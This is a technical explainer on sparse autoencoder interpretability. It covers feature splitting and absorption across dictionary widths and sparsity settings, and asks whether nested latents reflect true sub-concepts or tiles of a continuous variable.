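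The "a" latents fit this description. Peng and colleagues expressed the directions at width 2,048 as combinations of those at width 131,072. The combination for "ab" was 0.85 times the wider dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, and those for "ap" and "as" had similar proportions. The median cosine between directions for different "a" prefixes also fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, as one would expect if they had stopped sharing a parent component.

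In the pet example as described, the third latent doesn't help, because two latents already reconstruct everything. It becomes useful when the strengths of parent and child vary separately. If an input contains "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 0.5, a latent that mixes the two equally leaves a squared error of at least 0.125, while separate latents leave none. Variation in strength also discourages absorption. A child latent that includes part of the parent's direction adds too much of it when the child feature is strong and the parent feature is weak, and the parent latent can't correct this because its activation can't be negative.

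Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this account. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain family $i$, and let $T(n)$ be the sum of these shares over all families except the $n$ most common. A dictionary of width $m$ recovers the firing patterns of the parent and both its children if

$$p_i \ge C\; T\big(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor\big)$$

The division by 3 accounts for the three latents each family needs. As the dictionary gets wider, $T$ shrinks and rarer families meet the condition. The theorem assumes that each parent has two children, that exactly one of them is active whenever the parent is, and that strengths vary over a continuous range. The dictionary must also allow K active latents and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the width, but the theorem doesn't give a value for it that we could use to predict when the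 "a" latent returns.

The researchers tested two other hierarchies with known labels, one of cities, countries and continents and one of biological species. Averaged over categories, recovery was best at one of the two largest widths at every level of all three hierarchies. For the places, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without one.

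### The effect of allowing more latents to fire

The narrow dictionaries had a k of 32 and the widest a k of 128, so the comparison above changes both width and k. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained the dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents at a k of 128, and the temporary loss of the parent disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few latents to fire. They did not retrain the dictionary with 2,048 latents, so it is unknown how far its recall would have recovered.

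In the pet example, k matters because two mixed latents use only one of the k places for each pet, while separate latents for "pet" and "cat" use two. When k is small, the mixture frees a place for something else in the text. Shi and colleagues report a consistent pattern from a broad comparison of dictionaries, in which absorption became more common with both greater width and greater sparsity, with average rates of up to about 0.35.

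Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, isolated the effect of sparsity in simulated data. They used five features, with two active on average, and made one of them tend to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder that allowed an average of two active latents recovered all five features. They then started a second autoencoder from the correct solution but allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the feature they tended to occur with.

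Reconstruction error won't reveal that latents mix features. In a larger simulation with 50 features and an average of 11 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two dictionaries limited to five active latents. The dictionary with the true features had an error of 4.88, while the trained one, whose latents mixed features, had an error of 2.73. Allowing 18 active latents was also harmful, although many latents were still correct.

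One proposed guide to choosing k is the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, which should be lowest when latents mix the fewest features. In the simulation, it was lowest at the true k of 11. For dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once fewer than about 200 latents could fire per token, and latents were most useful for classification near the same point. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100 latents per token. The measure is better at ruling out values of k that are clearly too low than at finding the exact optimum, because some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

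Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the share of latents with a match at every larger width in five of the six dictionaries that Peng and colleagues retrained. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, the share fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. This may mean that 128 is too many for a narrow dictionary, even though it prevents the parent from disappearing.

### Which latents persist

Peng and colleagues called a latent in a narrow dictionary persistent if it had a partner in every wider one. They paired latents one-to-one between the narrow dictionary and each wider one, accepting only pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. They also tried matching latents by their activations over the training texts, with a minimum correlation of 0.7. By this measure, 59.7% of latents at width 4,096 were persistent for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. In both cases, latents that fired often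 were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

Many latents therefore do not split beyond recognition, but a latent can keep its direction while its firing set changes. The wide dictionary's "a" direction has a weight of 0.91 in the "a" latent at a width of 512 and 0.92 at 2,048, so a comparison of directions would almost certainly match the two latents. Yet the latent's recall on "ab" words fell from 0.962 to 0.236. In simulations, the researchers likewise found that setting k far too low made activations less persistent, and that it affected directions less.

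Some of the change between widths is simply variation between training runs. Peng and colleagues trained three of the Gemini dictionaries again from a different random start:

| Width | Latents matched in a second run at the same width | Latents matched at every larger width |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At a width of 32,768, nearly half the latents have no match even in another dictionary of the same width and k. If one of them is missing from a wider dictionary, that is weak evidence about the effect of width.

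### Parent–child pairs in the widest dictionary

Peng and colleagues also searched for hierarchies without using labels. They ran the Gemini dictionary with 131,072 latents over all of its training texts and counted a latent as firing when its activation exceeded 0.05. A pair qualified as parent and child if it met all of these conditions:

- The child fired at least 100 times, including at least 100 times together with the parent.
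- The parent fired more often than the child.
- The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for containment was at least 0.70.
- The reverse conditional was at most 0.50.
- Lift was at least 5.

The confidence interval makes the rule stricter for rare children. For a containment of 0.9, the interval's lower end is 0.826 if the child fires 100 times and 0.880 if it fires 1,000 times. The rule gave 154,316 pairs, and 114,762 remained after the researchers removed shortcuts. For example, they removed a link from food to cheddar when food also led to cheese and cheese to cheddar. The resulting lineages include food to potatoes to hash browns, and music to jazz to John Coltrane.

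The limit on the reverse conditional excludes near-duplicates, and the lift condition excludes any parent that fires on more than a fifth of the texts. But a frequent child qualifies with a containment only slightly above 0.70, well below the 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues required. Counting by passage also makes it easier for pairs to qualify as nested. The food hierarchy includes a latent for the standard sentence about percent daily values on nutrition labels, which accompanies food but isn't a kind of food. The published hierarchies contain 66 latents that the researchers chose for readability, so they don't indicate how many of the 114,762 pairs would make sense.

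### Splitting without end

Dorrell reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about wide dictionaries. As width increases, splitting continues until every ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a half-line starting at the autoencoder's offset, so inputs on the same ray differ only in their distance from the offset.

The argument depends on the L1 penalty. Suppose latents with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ fire on the same input with activations $a$ and $b$. A new latent that points along their sum could contribute exactly the same vector with a single activation, and

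$$\lVert a\,w_1 + b\,w_2 \rVert_2 < a + b$$

whenever the two directions differ. The same saving drives absorption. If latents are plentiful, the input gets its own, and only inputs on the same ray can share one without extra cost. In this limit, no two latents fire together, so there are no nested pairs at all.

The penalty also determines where splitting stops. In Dorrell's version of the loss, which multiplies the L1 term by $2\lambda$, another latent can't lower the loss once every input's reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$ long. Inputs within $\lambda$ of the offset need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four fired, one for each arm.

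Dictionaries trained on real data are very far from the limit. Peng and colleagues' widest dictionary has one latent for about every 685 training texts. Dorrell's proof that every local optimum is global requires at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ inputs, or about four quadrillion latents for 90 million texts. Dorrell calls this setting unrealistic and uses it to work out the direction in which the loss moves solutions as dictionaries grow.

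Much of the disagreement comes from the different losses. Peng and colleagues used no L1 penalty, so a second firing latent adds no penalty as long as both fit within k. When k is too small, TopK also favors combining parent and child, which probably happened at 2,048. The two theories also make different assumptions about training. Dorrell studies exact optima and ignores the limits of the encoder, while Peng and colleagues need only an approximately optimal dictionary.

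Their assumptions about the data and the dictionary differ too. Dorrell considers a finite set of inputs, which a large enough dictionary can memorise one by one. Peng and colleagues assume that feature strengths fill a continuous range, which no finite set of rays can cover. They also require that sparse combinations of latents never nearly cancel. This condition has a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and it implies that the cosine between any two decoder directions is at most $1 - \gamma^2$, or 0.75 if $\gamma$ is 0.5. Endless splitting would need directions much closer together than that, so the theory excludes it by assumption, but training does not enforce the condition.

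These differences don't settle whether the "a" latent would remain in a dictionary of, say, ten million latents. Peng and colleagues would expect it to remain if k is suitable. Dorrell's argument implies that with an L1 penalty it should eventually disappear again. The theorem of Peng and colleagues covers dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has features, but the number of features is unknown. Training both kinds of autoencoder on the same embeddings at much larger widths would test this directly.

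*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers some evidence about L1 dictionaries from small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on simple tasks that limit how many meaningful features there can be. As dictionary width increased from 32 to 1,024 latents, the number of features levelled off with an L1 coefficient of at least 0.1 but kept growing with 0.01. A coefficient of 10 suppressed features altogether.

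This agrees with Dorrell's stopping rule, in which a weaker penalty permits finer splitting. It is also compatible with the finding that a larger k prevents splitting, even though lowering the L1 coefficient and raising k both let more latents fire. Lowering the L1 coefficient also makes reconstruction error matter more relative to the penalty, so additional latents can reduce the loss by representing finer detail. Raising k doesn't change the importance of reconstruction error and only lets the parent fire alongside its child.

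### Before comparing two widths

Before comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one, a tester should check whether both allow the same number of latents to fire. If they don't, a split might be due to either width or sparsity. The best design is a grid of at least three widths with several values of k, the number of latents allowed to fire, at each width. The average decoder cosine can be used to exclude values of k that are clearly too low. For L1 autoencoders, the penalty coefficient takes the place of k. If the parent latent disappears at a k of 32 and returns at 128 with the width unchanged, its absence reflects the choice of k more than the concept.

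Each setting also needs a second training run from a different random start. The tester should compute containment against the parent in the narrow dictionary and against any broad latent in the wide one, using several thresholds and the same corpus throughout. If a full grid takes too much compute, the most useful single addition is the control Peng and colleagues ran, retraining the narrow dictionary with the k of the wide one.

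## Why pieces of a continuous variable can pass the same test

A family of latents can nest at every threshold, dictionary width and value of k and still consist of tiles, each covering one range of a continuous variable. The controls described so far test for parents and children with unrelated meanings, so they miss tiles, whose meanings are related. For example, latents for freezing, mild and hot weather belong under a latent for temperature, but their nesting doesn't show that the model distinguishes three kinds of temperature.

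### How latents divide a circle

Michaud and colleagues used an L1 penalty to train ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1, and the latents tiled the circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions pointed outwards at different angles, each towards its latent's arc. The loss levelled off only once the autoencoders had dozens of latents.

A short calculation shows why more latents lower the loss. Assume that $n$ decoder directions are evenly spaced and that the two nearest directions reconstruct each point exactly. Half the gap between neighbouring directions is $h = \pi/n$. For a point at angle $\varphi$ from the middle of the gap, the two activations $a$ and $b$ satisfy

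$$a + b = \frac{\cos\varphi}{\cos h}, \qquad \text{average over the gap} = \frac{\tan h}{h}$$

A point on a decoder direction has the lowest penalty, 1, and a point halfway between two neighboring directions has the highest. The average penalty is 1.273 with 4 latents, 1.055 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. Trained autoencoders also reconstruct points less accurately when this lowers the penalty enough, so their losses differ from these values. But adding latents has the same benefit, because more points then lie close to a decoder direction. This reduction in the penalty also drives the endless splitting in Dorrell's argument.

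All angles on a circle are equivalent, so another training run could rotate every boundary and reach the same loss. Dictionaries of different widths will still appear to nest, because a short arc usually fits inside a long one. If the arcs within each dictionary just touched, the 4-latent dictionary would have arcs of 90° and the 24-latent dictionary arcs of 15°. The four boundaries between the long arcs can cut at most four of the short ones, so at least 20 of the 24 latents would have a containment of 1 in one of the 4.

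### Step-shaped and gradual loss curves

A real dictionary has a limited number of latents and many features to represent. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat training as an allocation problem. If feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ of the $N$ latents, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

$L_i(n)$ is the lowest loss, including the sparsity penalty, that $n$ latents can achieve on that feature. The formula assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Real dictionaries violate both assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge. Absorption is one example of such a violation.

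For a discrete feature of strength 1, the loss curve is a step. The loss is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, and further latents don't change it. If every feature is discrete, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features.

A continuous feature can have a gradual curve instead, such as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, where each additional latent lowers the loss a little. If a continuous feature occurs on 10% of tokens, already has 100 latents and has $\beta = 0.5$, its next latent lowers the expected loss by about 0.00005. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first latent for a discrete feature lowers the loss by 0.9 times the feature's frequency. If the discrete feature occurs less than once in about 18,000 tokens, this reduction is smaller than the one from the continuous feature's 101st latent.

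The model's overall behaviour depends on how $\beta$ compares with the rate at which features become rarer. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and every feature has the same gradual loss curve. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to dictionary width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide would have latents for about five times as many features, and the remaining latents would become finer tiles.

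The model gives the most tiles to the most common continuous variables. A parent latent for such a variable fires often, and its children may too. Their containment in the parent would then be easy to measure accurately, but even an accurate measurement would not show whether the children are sub-concepts or pieces of a continuous variable.

### When distance from the centre varies

When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary from 0.5 to 2, as if a feature were stronger on some inputs than on others, the tiling stopped. The loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the subspace's dimension, or about four for a circle. The likely solution has two latents per axis, one for each direction, because activations can't be negative. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, where distance from the centre is fixed,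 the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

The shape of the region where a ReLU latent fires may explain this. A latent fires when $r\cos\varphi$ exceeds its cut-off, where $r$ is a point's distance from the origin and $\varphi$ is its angle from the latent's encoder direction. With a cut-off of 0.951, the latent fires within 18° of that direction when $r = 1$, within 62° when $r = 2$, and never when $r = 0.9$. No positive cut-off selects the same range of angles at every distance.

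TopK doesn't have this limitation if biases are small. Doubling $r$ doubles every latent's component, so the same latents remain the strongest. Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK latents divided activation space by angle, while latents trained with an L1 penalty divided it along straight boundaries. The experiments with varying distance used ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

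Michaud and colleagues consider variation in distance probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling, but they couldn't settle the question for real models because they knew neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, while the early plateau with varying distance corresponds to a very large $\beta$. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate is unreliable because the slope in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative.

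They also looked for tightly packed decoder directions, which fine tiling should produce. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't dividing up a variable. This is better evidence against very fine tiling than against coarse tiling, because latents evenly spaced around a circle have neighbours with a cosine above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them. With ten latents, the cosine is 0.81.

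Later work confirms that the shape of the data matters in real models. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how reconstruction error changed with width across 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the larger model, the curvature of a layer's activation vectors alone explained 93% of the variation between layers in how fast error fell as width increased, or 87% for layers left out of the fit. In a separate experiment with 150 synthetic manifolds, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. These results fit the idea that geometry controls the benefit of extra latents, but the paper studied whole layers, so it doesn't show that the extra latents tiled any particular variable.

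### Four tiles on an arc

A small example shows how well tiles can do on the nesting test. A parent latent fires on a 120° arc containing 12,000 evenly spread inputs, or 100 per degree. Child A fires from 0° to 36°, B from 28° to 64°, C from 56° to 92° and D from 84° to 120°. The table gives the number of inputs on which each combination of children fires, first with a threshold of zero and then with a higher threshold for the children.

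| Children that fire | Inputs, threshold zero | Inputs, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| A and B | 800 | 0 |
| B only | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| B and C | 800 | 0 |
| C only | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| C and D | 800 | 0 |
| D only | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| None | 0 | 800 |

At a threshold of zero, every child's firing set lies inside the parent's, and every input activates at least one child, so containment and union coverage are both 1. The sizes of the children's firing sets add up to 14,400 inputs, which gives a multiplicity of 1.2.

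The higher threshold trims 4° from each end of every child's range. If a child's activation is proportional to how far its match exceeds the cut-off, this threshold is about 39% of its maximum activation. The children now fire on 4–32°, 32–60°, 60–88° and 88–116°. They no longer overlap, and they cover 11,200 of the 12,000 inputs (93%). Containment is still 1 and multiplicity is now 1, so this family is closer to a partition than the near-partition in the earlier comparison of four families.

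Discrete categories can produce the same counts. A corpus might contain 2,800 commas, 2,800 periods, 2,800 question marks, 2,800 semicolons and 800 other punctuation marks. A punctuation latent and one child latent for each of the four named marks would then reproduce the right-hand column of the table.

The overlaps in the middle column don't require a continuous variable either, because a tokenizer may join two punctuation marks into one token. For example, A could fire on commas, B on closing quotation marks, C on periods and D on closing brackets. If 800 tokens combine a comma with a quotation mark, 800 a period with a quotation mark and 800 a period with a bracket, these features would produce the middle column, given suitable numbers of single marks. Punctuation habits would then explain why only neighbours overlap, though a tester might suspect an ordered variable.

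### Why no count can settle the question

The example is a case of a general limit. For each input, record a one or a zero for the parent and for every child. Call this list the on/off pattern $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the share of inputs that have it. The containment of child $i$ is then

$$P(p \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{s:\; s_p = 1,\; s_i = 1} q(s)}{\sum_{s:\; s_i = 1} q(s)}$$

Union coverage, multiplicity, Jaccard overlap, lift and the reverse conditional are also ratios built from sums of these shares. The results of any statistical model fitted to the patterns alone also depend only on these shares, and this includes the Ising couplings that Bhalla and colleagues use to group latents.

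For any set of shares $q$, we can construct a discrete source and a continuous one. The discrete source has one category for each pattern $s$, chooses that category with probability $q(s)$, and turns on the latents in the pattern. The continuous source divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval of length $q(s)$ for each pattern. It then picks a number uniformly from that range and turns on the latents in the pattern whose interval contains the number. Both sources give the same value for every set statistic. A larger corpus improves the estimate of $q$ but doesn't help distinguish the two sources.

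One objection is that the continuous source may need a latent to fire on several separate intervals, while we usually imagine a tile as a single interval. If each latent must fire on a single interval of a line, some patterns are impossible. Three intervals that overlap in every pair always share at least one point. So three children that overlap in every pair but never all fire together can't be single intervals on a line, although they can be three arcs that together cover a circle.

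However, the counts that look most like successful refinement, where the children divide the parent's inputs without overlap, are always compatible with simple tiling of a continuous variable. Non-overlapping intervals can match children of any size, with gaps for inputs that no child covers.

Weighting each firing by its strength doesn't necessarily help. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* includes a simple model of splitting in which the parent has activation $z$, and child $i$ has the same activation on a set of inputs $A_i$ and zero elsewhere. The sets don't overlap, they cover all inputs, and every latent has the same decoder direction. The paper's matching method assigns each child a share of the parent equal to

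$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2\,\mathbf{1}_{A_i}]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

This is the share of the parent's average squared activation that falls in $A_i$. The shares would be the same whether the sets were punctuation marks or temperature ranges, as long as the squared activations were distributed among them in the same way. Real children usually have different decoder directions, which on/off counts don't determine, so geometry could in principle add information.

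### Tiles and the reconstruction condition

Tiles can also meet the reconstruction condition of Cao and colleagues, which requires both decoders to align with the child's concept. This condition uses geometry, but its purpose is to reject unrelated pairs. In the arc example, suppose the parent's decoder points to 60° and each child's decoder points to the centre of its range (18°, 46°, 74° or 102°). If the direction for each child's concept also points to that centre, the child's decoder has a cosine of 1 with the concept direction. The parent's decoder has a cosine of 0.97 for the two inner children and 0.74 for the two outer ones.

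The reconstruction scores are therefore 0.74 to 0.97, above the limit of 0.71 for perpendicular decoders. A trained probe might not point exactly at the centre. For an outer tile, all the siblings lie on one side, so the probe may tilt away from them and lower the parent's score.

Tiles can also pass the top-five ranking that Cao and colleagues used to compare autoencoders. Within this family, the parent ranks second for the inner children. For the outer children it ranks third, behind the child itself and the neighbouring sibling, which has a cosine of 0.88. All four parent-child pairs would pass unless enough latents outside the family aligned better with the child than the parent does.

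With twelve tiles of 10° each, the parent would rank seventh for the two end tiles because five siblings would be closer. Those pairs would fail only because the family contains many similar latents. A discrete category with equally similar siblings would fail for the same reason.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Whether tiles look like a partition depends on how much they overlap. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold, which they call capture, shattering and dilution. The last column of the table gives the multiplicity each would produce if a parent latent fired on the whole manifold and the tester included every latent in the group.

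| Regime | Latents in the group | Which latents fire | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the dimensions the manifold spans | The same ones everywhere | Equal to the number of latents |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few in each region | Near 1 |
| Dilution | Many | Several in each region, with gradual changes between regions | Well above 1 |

Under capture, the latents act like coordinates: the same few are active at every point, and their strengths encode the position. Each has nearly the same firing set as the parent, so the test would find near-duplicates. Under dilution, the latents' firing sets overlap and together cover the parent's, so they pass a test of nesting but fail a test of partition. Only shattering produces firing sets that look like a partition of the parent's.

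Strict shattering makes reconstruction less accurate. If a single latent represents a 36° arc of a circle, the squared error is about 3% of the squared length on average and almost 10% at the ends. Two overlapping latents can remove this error by combining their directions, so the reconstruction loss favours overlap between neighbouring tiles when the autoencoder allows enough latents to fire.

Bhalla and colleagues measured the effect of k in a simulation with 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input combined four manifolds, and the TopK autoencoders had 512 latents. Capture was best when k was close to 4. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when k was lower, and as k increased up to 25, more and more redundant latents fired on each point (dilution). A larger k can bring back a missing parent, as in the experiments on words starting with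 "a", but for a continuous variable it may also make the children overlap more.

The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each input. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis used only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they repeatedly added the latent that explained the most remaining variance and measured how well the selected group reconstructed the manifold.

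Under capture, reconstruction should stop improving once the group has as many latents as the manifold has dimensions. Instead it kept improving well past that point, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders were in the dilution regime. But their curve averages over manifolds and architectures, so individual variables could still be close to shattering.

### Tuning curves for years and other ordered variables

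The year manifold shows how dilution appears in individual latents. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts that each named one of 199 years, and the prompts' activation vectors formed a helix. For each dictionary, they plotted the activations of the ten most relevant latents against the year. These plots are tuning curves, a neuroscience term for plots of how strongly a cell responds to each value of a variable.

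The curves rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. In most dictionaries, some latents followed the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. So some latents fire on several separate parts of a continuous variable, which weakens the objection that a tile must be one unbroken interval.

The choice of children can hide dilution. In an idealised example, a parent latent fires on 200 consecutive years, ten latents each fire on one last digit, and 20 latents each fire on one decade. The year 1987 activates the latent for 7 and the latent for the 1980s. All 30 latents nest in the parent, with a union coverage of 1 and a multiplicity of 2. If the tester proposes only the decade latents or only the digit latents as children, multiplicity drops to 1 and the children partition the years perfectly, as they would in refinement.

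Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found overlapping tiles in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break to predict where fixed-width text breaks. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works across several layers, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents covered character counts up to 150, with wider ranges at higher counts. The ranges overlapped, with one latent firing at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65.

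At most character counts, two of the ten latents were active, so their multiplicity is about 2 at a threshold of zero. Their activations rose and fell roughly like sine waves. If one falls as a cosine while the next rises as a sine, the two cross at 71% of their maximum, so neighbours are disjoint only if the threshold is at least that high. Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of other sizes, although some split further according to the width of the line. A family of tiles can therefore be fairly stable across dictionary sizes, so this stability is not evidence that its members are categories.

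Some ordered variables don't produce a tidy family of latents. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. They called a latent selective if its average activation at some value of the variable was more than three times its mean. For bracket nesting depth, 15 of the 20 latents that varied most with depth were selective at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B. For indentation and table rows, the best layers had between 7 and 10 selective latents out of 20, and these mostly marked the start, such as the first row.

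For number size, 10 or 12 of the top 20 latents were selective, but none rose or fell steadily with size, and the tuning curves were erratic. Even the bracket family separates depths only coarsely, because the average activation vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical.

The bracket latents also show how a parent and child could both come from one variable. Bassi and Tomar plotted one latent whose activation increased steadily with depth and another that peaked at the greatest depth. If the increasing latent fires wherever the peaked one does, containment is 1 and "deeply nested" would pass as a sub-concept of "nested", even though the two latents may differ only in the depth at which they begin to fire.

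## What further evidence separates tiles from categories

On/off counts can't settle whether siblings are tiles or categories, but the pattern of overlaps between siblings can make one explanation more likely if we assume that each tile covers a single unbroken region. Activation strengths, repeated training runs, activation vectors, and experiments that change those vectors provide stronger evidence.

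### Which siblings overlap

Tiles should overlap mainly with their neighbours, so the overlaps form a chain along an open range such as temperature, or a ring around a cycle such as hue. Categories may not overlap at all, or they may overlap wherever latents activate incorrectly, in which case the overlaps follow no particular order.

The first table counts shared inputs for the four arcs in the earlier example. The diagonal gives the size of each child's firing set.

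| Four arcs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,600 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 800 | 3,600 | 800 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 800 | 3,600 | 800 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 800 | 3,600 |

The second table is for four made-up categories that the latents confuse at random.

| Four categories | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,600 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| B | 400 | 3,600 | 400 | 400 |
| C | 400 | 400 | 3,600 | 400 |
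| D | 400 | 400 | 400 | 3,600 |

Both families have a containment and union coverage of 1 and a multiplicity of 1.2, and they differ only in how the overlaps are arranged. In real data, chance would change each count of 400 by about 20, far too little to produce a chain.

With only four children, though, a chain is weak evidence. If exactly three of the six possible pairs overlapped, chosen at random, they would form a chain 60% of the time. A ring of seven children is stronger evidence, because seven overlapping pairs chosen at random would form a single ring only about 0.3% of the time. The evidence is also stronger if the chain follows an order known in advance, such as from freezing to hot.

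Categories can also form a chain or a ring if some are easier to confuse than others. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to the days next to it. Latents for seven separate days could therefore overlap in a ring if each also fires weakly when the model gives its day only some of the probability.

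Tiles don't have to overlap in a chain. Colour latents that divide both hue and lightness would form a mesh, and a latent for years ending in 7 would overlap with the latents for every decade. The character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap in a chain, but using this pattern to classify an unknown family is untested.

### Raising the firing threshold

A tile's activation falls gradually towards its edge, so its borders should move smoothly as the threshold rises. A category latent may respond strongly to every clear instance, in which case its firing set hardly changes until the threshold is high. The table compares an inner tile from the arc example with a category latent whose activations are spread evenly between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

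| Threshold (% of maximum) | Inputs on which the tile fires | Inputs shared with each neighbour | Inputs on which the category latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 800 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 3,414 | 614 | 3,600 |
| 25 | 3,114 | 314 | 3,600 |
| 50 | 2,540 | 0 | 3,600 |
| 75 | 1,794 | 0 | 2,250 |

The shape of the curve does not always separate tiles from categories. A category latent loses inputs smoothly, as a tile does, if its concept occurs at many different strengths. A JumpReLU autoencoder's cut-off removes the weakest activations, which can make a tile look like a category. Using the encoder's values from before the cut-off avoids this.

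Which inputs a latent loses is more informative than how many it loses. A latent for mild weather should first lose the temperatures at either end of its range, and a neighbouring latent should fire on those inputs. A comma latent should first lose odd cases, such as commas inside numbers, on which no sibling fires. This prediction follows from the geometry of tiles and still needs to be tested on a trained dictionary.

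### Ising couplings

Raw overlap also reflects firing rates and shared dependence on a third latent. To remove these effects, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. For each latent $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if it fires on an input and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each on/off pattern the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

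The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the conditional dependence between latents $i$ and $j$, and is zero if there is none. The fitting procedure resembles the regression behind the conditional-dependence graphs, including its penalty, but uses on/off states instead of activation strengths.

For a model of just two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

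$$J = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}}\; n_{\text{second only}}}$$

Suppose that arcs A and B come from a corpus of 1,000,000 inputs. Both latents fire on 800 inputs, each fires without the other on 2,800, and neither fires on 993,600. The coupling between A and B is 1.15, a strong positive association, but it arises only because both fire only on inputs that contain the parent's concept. If the model also includes the parent, the coupling depends only on the 12,000 inputs where the parent fires. Neither A nor B fires on 5,600 of those, and the coupling falls to −0.14.

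Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four other similarity measures: the cosine between decoder directions, the conditional probability of firing together, the correlation between activation strengths, and pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of lift. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether each measure grouped the nine latents by manifold. Ising couplings and conditional probability gave the clearest groups, while decoder cosine and correlation failed to recover the groups.

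The test covered only nine latents, which the researchers had chosen using labels. When they grouped all the latents in a dictionary by the size of the couplings, without labels, they again found groups for temperature and colours, along with a previously unknown group about measurement error and imprecision in science.

These results concern which latents belong together, but a correct group may still consist of categories. Bhalla and colleagues interpret mostly negative couplings within a large group as shattering, and mixed signs as dilution. But a negative coupling only means that two latents tend to exclude each other, as latents for commas and question marks also do, so a family of discrete categories would look like a shattered manifold.

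The arrangement of the couplings may be more useful than their sign. On the parent's inputs, neighbouring arcs have a coupling of −0.14 when calculated pair by pair, while arcs A and C never fire together, so their coupling is as negative as the penalty allows. In the family with random confusions, every pair has a coupling of about −0.40. The arrangement of the arcs' couplings is the chain pattern with the firing rates removed, and it is just as untested.

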